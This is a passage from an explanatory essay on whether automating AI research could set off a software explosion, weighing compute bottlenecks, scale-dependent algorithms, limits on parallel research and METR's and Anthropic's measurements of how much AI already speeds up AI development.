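They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which are about as large as the largest training runs. A developer whose compute doubles while its largest models need ten times as much can run only a fifth as many as before. Better algorithms don't raise this number in the calculation, because they make the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor. With this change, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically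 indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Both results come from the same shift in spending towards compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, so the shift looks like companies substituting compute for staff. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. Companies therefore spent a larger share of their money on experiments even as the relative price of an experiment rose, as they would if staff couldn't replace experiments.

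The second result is weaker than it looks. Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of research to training compute, which makes each company's number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Their regression also controls for training compute, which is three times the research compute they are trying to explain, so the estimate mostly reflects changes in headcount.

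The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted their calculation, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 brings back a ceiling, of roughly 300 with equal weights. The study helps identify the main question, which is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. But it covers only four companies and much of its data is estimated, so it provides only weak evidence for an answer.

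### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that the factory estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers all matched its top employee with one whose researchers all matched its median employee. Their median guess was that the first would progress six times as fast.

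Elasticities also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, which may take a factory years. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, for example by running smaller experiments, stopping failures early and catching bugs before a run starts. They could also switch to methods that need few large experiments, such as better software around an existing model. The compute objection has to hold for every such approach, because a developer can choose whichever makes best use of abundant labour.

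Another reply is that if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. This contradicts the assumption that one input stays fixed, but it doesn't help if the experiments have to grow in size along with the largest models.

History provides evidence against a low elasticity. A reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an influential image-recognition system from 2012, while frontier research labour had grown by only three or four. Suppose companies split their research budgets evenly between compute and labour in 2012, and ρ was −0.4. Once compute had grown 10,000 times more than labour, it would be so abundant that its share of the budget should have fallen to about 2%, but its share has actually risen.

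Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments. The number of such experiments hasn't grown by close to eight orders of magnitude. Davidson thinks it has fallen, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. He argues that progress would have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck. Another reader replied that, however large its main training run becomes, a company can use half as much compute again to run 500 experiments, each a thousandth of that run's size. If companies did this, steady progress would be consistent with a bottleneck.

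In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute.

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800, all at today's median level | 4,000 of mixed ability | 200,000, all among the best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
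| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

They guess that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's entire output. If faster and better researchers make that much difference between the slow company and the ordinary one, the automated company should beat the ordinary one by at least a similar factor, and their best guess is a factor of 20. Anyone who expects much less has to explain why extra labour stops helping at just about the speed and ability of present human researchers.

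One possible explanation is that companies have hired until labour and compute were in balance, so that losing researchers hurts more than gaining them helps. Similarly, a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water gets a far smaller harvest, but a hundred times the usual water hardly improves it. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* rejects this explanation because compute has already varied enormously without either labour or compute becoming useless. A critic replied in the comments that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which hasn't varied nearly as much.

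One proposed way to avoid a compute bottleneck is to stop enlarging the largest models. A company with automated researchers could aim for a training run of 10^25 operations and test many ideas near that size. This would give up perhaps three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. Working at 20 times the usual speed, the researchers could make that up in under three months. The critic called this strategy plausible but still thought that experiments could be too small to be informative. He or she asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

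Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a compute bottleneck would matter little at first but could matter a lot after several orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10–40% chance that software will improve training efficiency 100,000-fold within a year. The Epoch AI post predicts stronger bottlenecks, but its estimate for a similar increase, about 15%, is within Davidson's range.

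### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The critic's question about GPT-2 concerns scale-dependent algorithms, which save more compute in large models than in small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured this effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers and LSTMs (the design that transformers replaced) and comparing the compute each needed to reach the same prediction error.

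The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a fairly high error, and 29 times as much at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. If these results are extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Most later refinements, such as better ways to represent a token's position, showed no sign of becoming more valuable at larger scales, and their combined effect was modest.

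Software efficiency can appear to rise without any new research. Suppose a developer trains ever larger transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design. The models become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage of transformers grows with scale, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A study that uses the LSTM comparison and attributes the gain to new research will overestimate r.

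Fixed compute would end that kind of growth. It could also make new algorithms harder to find, since an idea that is excellent at full scale may look mediocre in a small-scale test. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the Epoch AI post says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

However, the conclusion extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that used fewer than 10^17 operations to models that used about 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues also tested only one LSTM design, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

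*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a survey of published methods and tests on a model with 165 million parameters. Three methods that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. For methods that need large scale, published gains were factors of 10 to 50 or more. Multi-query attention, for example, which reduces the memory that attention uses, offered little to the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew.

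Josephson answers Davidson's point about small experiments by noting that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 chips. That is little compared with a full training run but far more compute than most researchers could get a few years ago. Companies may be learning from these mid-sized tests, which would explain why progress continued while full-scale experiments were rare. Josephson classified the methods partly from the literature, without testing each at several scales, so the comparison between 3.5 and 50 is rough.

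An algorithm that is useful only at large scale may still be discoverable at small scale. Researchers invented both the transformer and multi-query attention with much less compute than developers use today. In the LSTM comparison, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, though they knew what they were looking for. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If AI researchers got better at this kind of extrapolation, they could run more useful experiments on the same hardware. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows how far such extrapolation can go.

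Scale dependence may also explain less of past progress than the LSTM comparison suggests. Much software progress may have come from better training data. Models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which Epoch AI considers easier to explain by data than by scale. Such data can come from a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capability and took about 3% as much compute to train. But someone had to train the larger model first, so this is better evidence that developers can reduce the compute an existing capability requires than that they can reach a new capability without more compute.

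The LSTM comparison loosely resembles Strassen's method, which saves a larger share of the multiplications on larger tables. In both cases the better method has a more favourable exponent, so its advantage grows with size. But the exponents in the LSTM comparison describe how prediction error falls with training compute, not how many steps an algorithm takes.

### How many researchers can work at once

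Even with plenty of compute for experiments, a developer would have to find something useful for each additional AI researcher to do. The usual models account for duplicated work with the exponent λ. If λ is 0.7, a million times as many researchers do only about 16,000 times as much research, though the models put no upper limit on the gain from adding more.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that there must be a limit at any given time to how much parallel research can speed up progress. A second factory can double car output by making the same cars, but a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, make and test changes, probably over several rounds.

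Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes to the factory at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In this model, the speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel.

If parallelisation technology improves as fast as research effort grows, the usual conclusions about r still hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, although an r below 1 still rules one out when inputs are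 fixed.

AIs may be easier to organise than people. New copies start with everything the original knows, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that the switch to AI researchers could bring a large one-off increase in how many can work together. But copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did. Developers could reduce this problem by training AIs to think differently from one another. Each AI could also become more intelligent, which would help even if adding more of them did not.

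Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. The argument strongly supports the existence of some limit, but it doesn't establish where that limit is. A limit of ten times the present speed would hold back an explosion almost immediately, while a limit of 10,000 times would hardly matter in the early stages.

The clearest sequential constraint is training, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, the developer can finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden modified their model so that AIs retrain from scratch, and their broad conclusion stayed the same. Training time would limit progress more if each new capability needed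 a longer run than the last.

Coordination and the time that sequential steps take are both separate issues from an algorithm's running-time exponent. Coordination can fail even when the chips are idle, for instance if a million AIs can think of only a thousand experiments worth running.

Trammell proposes measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The results would show at what point extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that point shifts with better coordination tools.

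## How far AI has sped up AI research so far

The models of a software explosion describe what might happen once AI does all the research. AI already does some of it, and people have started to measure the effect, mostly at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Their results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up. The range is wide partly because some figures measure how fast people write code, others how much research they get done, and others how fast the resulting AIs become more capable.

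### From code to capability

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the effect on research by assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that research output is the square root of code output times the square root of everything else. Under these assumptions, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

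Better software also requires experiments, and faster coding doesn't increase the computing power available for them. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays on its previous trend, 2.8 times the labour gives 1.8 times the software progress. The last row of the table also assumes, as Davidson and Houlden did earlier, that software accounts for half of AI progress and hardware growth for the other half.

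| What speeds up | By how much | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | – |
| Research per person | 2.8 times | Thinking, writing and discussion |
| Software progress | 1.8 times | Compute for experiments |
| Growth in capability | 1.4 times | Growth in training compute |

An eightfold gain in coding can therefore be a 40% gain in the quantity that matters most for the self-improvement loop.

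The eightfold figure also fits poorly with a strict reading of Amdahl's law. Suppose each piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each took half the time. If coding became instant, researchers would have twice as much time for the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. But they are producing eight times as much. Kwa concludes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The two could be much poorer substitutes only if AI made an hour of coding more than 23 times as productive and researchers spent less than 17% of their time coding.

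That inference fails if much of the new code is worthless, which is quite possible. Kwa describes METR colleagues using AI to build a web page that draws a project's task dependencies, or to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. AI may also write more lines for the same job. In an early METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4. In a version of the model where AI helps less with important code, research per person then rises only about twofold. Kwa's overall guess is a 2.5-fold increase. If AI also made the non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the original estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

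### Trials with software developers

That early trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025, is still the best-known controlled experiment on AI and programming. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

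Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster. They knew their code very well, and the models are long out of date, so the slowdown is a poor guide to AI companies in late 2026. The developers' misjudgment is more relevant, because many of the later figures are people's estimates of their own speed.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change.

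The second trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from joining. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken. METR thinks the results are likely a lower bound on the speedup and is redesigning the study, so there is still no good controlled measurement of how much recent tools speed up coding, let alone AI research.

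### What Anthropic has reported

Companies' own figures cover the right people but lack a control group. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their output. Yet in the April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. It wrote that the gains were "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kwa points out that the two figures are compatible. With Greenblatt's exponents, doubling the overall pace takes a 3.5-fold gain in research per person even before accounting for hardware growth, and people tend to overestimate their own gains.

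METR (2026) had little confidence in an earlier survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it based this judgment largely on other evidence.

Anthropic's estimates rose over the following months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from one for a Haiku model. In its public risk report that August, the company said AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, and METR calculated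 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, the public report would have been more informative if it had put the factor at "about two" instead of "less than two".

In September Anthropic began publishing measures of how much of its research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how it divides its compute (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline number, which is a share of the work and doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the original work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to 1.35 times. A larger speedup has to come partly from help with work that people still lead.

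### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence dates from November. METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

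The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio was 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

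Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. That reading no longer fits once the chart includes unreleased internal models.

This is also a measurement of benchmark scores, and models are approaching the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even public models' research skills are getting harder to measure. METR considers the link between such scores and messier real work uncertain.

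Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" on the grounds that it could help competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which someone would need to test the argument from superlinear algorithms.

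METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it has sometimes disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's estimate of a doubling deserves to be taken seriously, though it is one team's judgement about one company.

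### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up for reasons other than AI, such as a new training method that happened to work well. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster.

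The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. METR's figures lead to roughly the same value. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 90% faster, and four-fifths of that is 72%, or about 1.7 times the old rate. So the 1.7 is a reworking of METR's assessment and shouldn't count as a second measurement.

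Under the table's assumptions, a 1.7-fold gain in capability growth requires 2.4 times the software progress, which in turn requires about five times the research per person. That is roughly double Kwa's estimate for coding agents a few months earlier.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets an even higher figure. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If capability grows twice as fast but hardware progress doesn't speed up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally for software, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that it now needs to be about tenfold.

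Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure. Both numbers are uncertain, because the tenfold figure comes from multiplying several rough assumptions, and the 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that METR gives AI too much credit. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Part of the speedup then comes from the added compute, and AI's share falls below half. With Greenblatt's exponents, if labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI alone would then have made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

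The incentive to buy more compute is real, but it doesn't show how much was bought. METR's confident statement is about training compute, so compute for experiments may have grown faster. Davidson (2026) disagrees in *Updates from METR report*, writing that only labour has accelerated. Regular figures on how Anthropic divides its compute could settle this. If Tadepalli is right that labour and compute grew together, the past year tells us much less about how a self-improvement loop would run on fixed hardware.

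### What remains slow

Coding has sped up most. Within coding, AI probably helps more with low-stakes work than with code that could ruin a large experiment, because someone still has to review that code carefully. In Kwa's example, AI makes low-stakes coding 23 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times as fast, but these figures are assumptions chosen to fit the eightfold total.

Research judgement was the weak point in Anthropic's April system card, and it was still a weakness in the autumn. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers did describe "signs of life". The other obvious constraint is the time experiments take to run.

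None of these is an algorithm with superlinear running time. Choosing a promising experiment is not a routine with a known input size and exponent, and reviewing code is slow because people read slowly. Experiments do contain superlinear routines, such as full attention on long texts, but a shortage of compute would delay research even without them.

Because of the redactions, a superlinear routine could be important somewhere in Anthropic's process without outsiders knowing. But METR saw the private evidence and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is evidence against an imminent limit of any kind, but it doesn't rule out a routine that takes up little of the running time at first and most of it later, as the cubic routine does in the example of 99N + N^3.

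### The forecasts of November 2026

Forecasters disagree about how far this trend will go. Lifland and colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

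Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the easier milestone of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the change in November.

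| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much extra research speed each point of capability brings | July or December 2027 |
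| Extrapolation of automation levels at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported gains | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods rely heavily on data from the same company. Before November, even the most aggressive version of the full model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by now. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up therefore relies on settings that the forecasters had considered unlikely, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later. Lowering the November figure to 1.4, as Tadepalli's argument implies, would presumably move it later again.

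According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected a much smaller speed-up this year, between 1.15 and 1.3 times.

Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than it seemed but is less confident about what follows. He divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, that labour produces more total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. Evidence from the past year suggests that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. It also rules out the strongest compute-bottleneck views of the second link, which imply that extra labour would barely have helped. The third link looks only slightly stronger than he had thought.

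METR's findings don't rule out a compute limit that arrives somewhat later, which Davidson always considered the most plausible version. Progress might also slow if many of the best algorithms appear only when developers train at ever larger scales. He thinks whether the self-improvement loop accelerates on fixed hardware "could go either way". Even if it doesn't, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.
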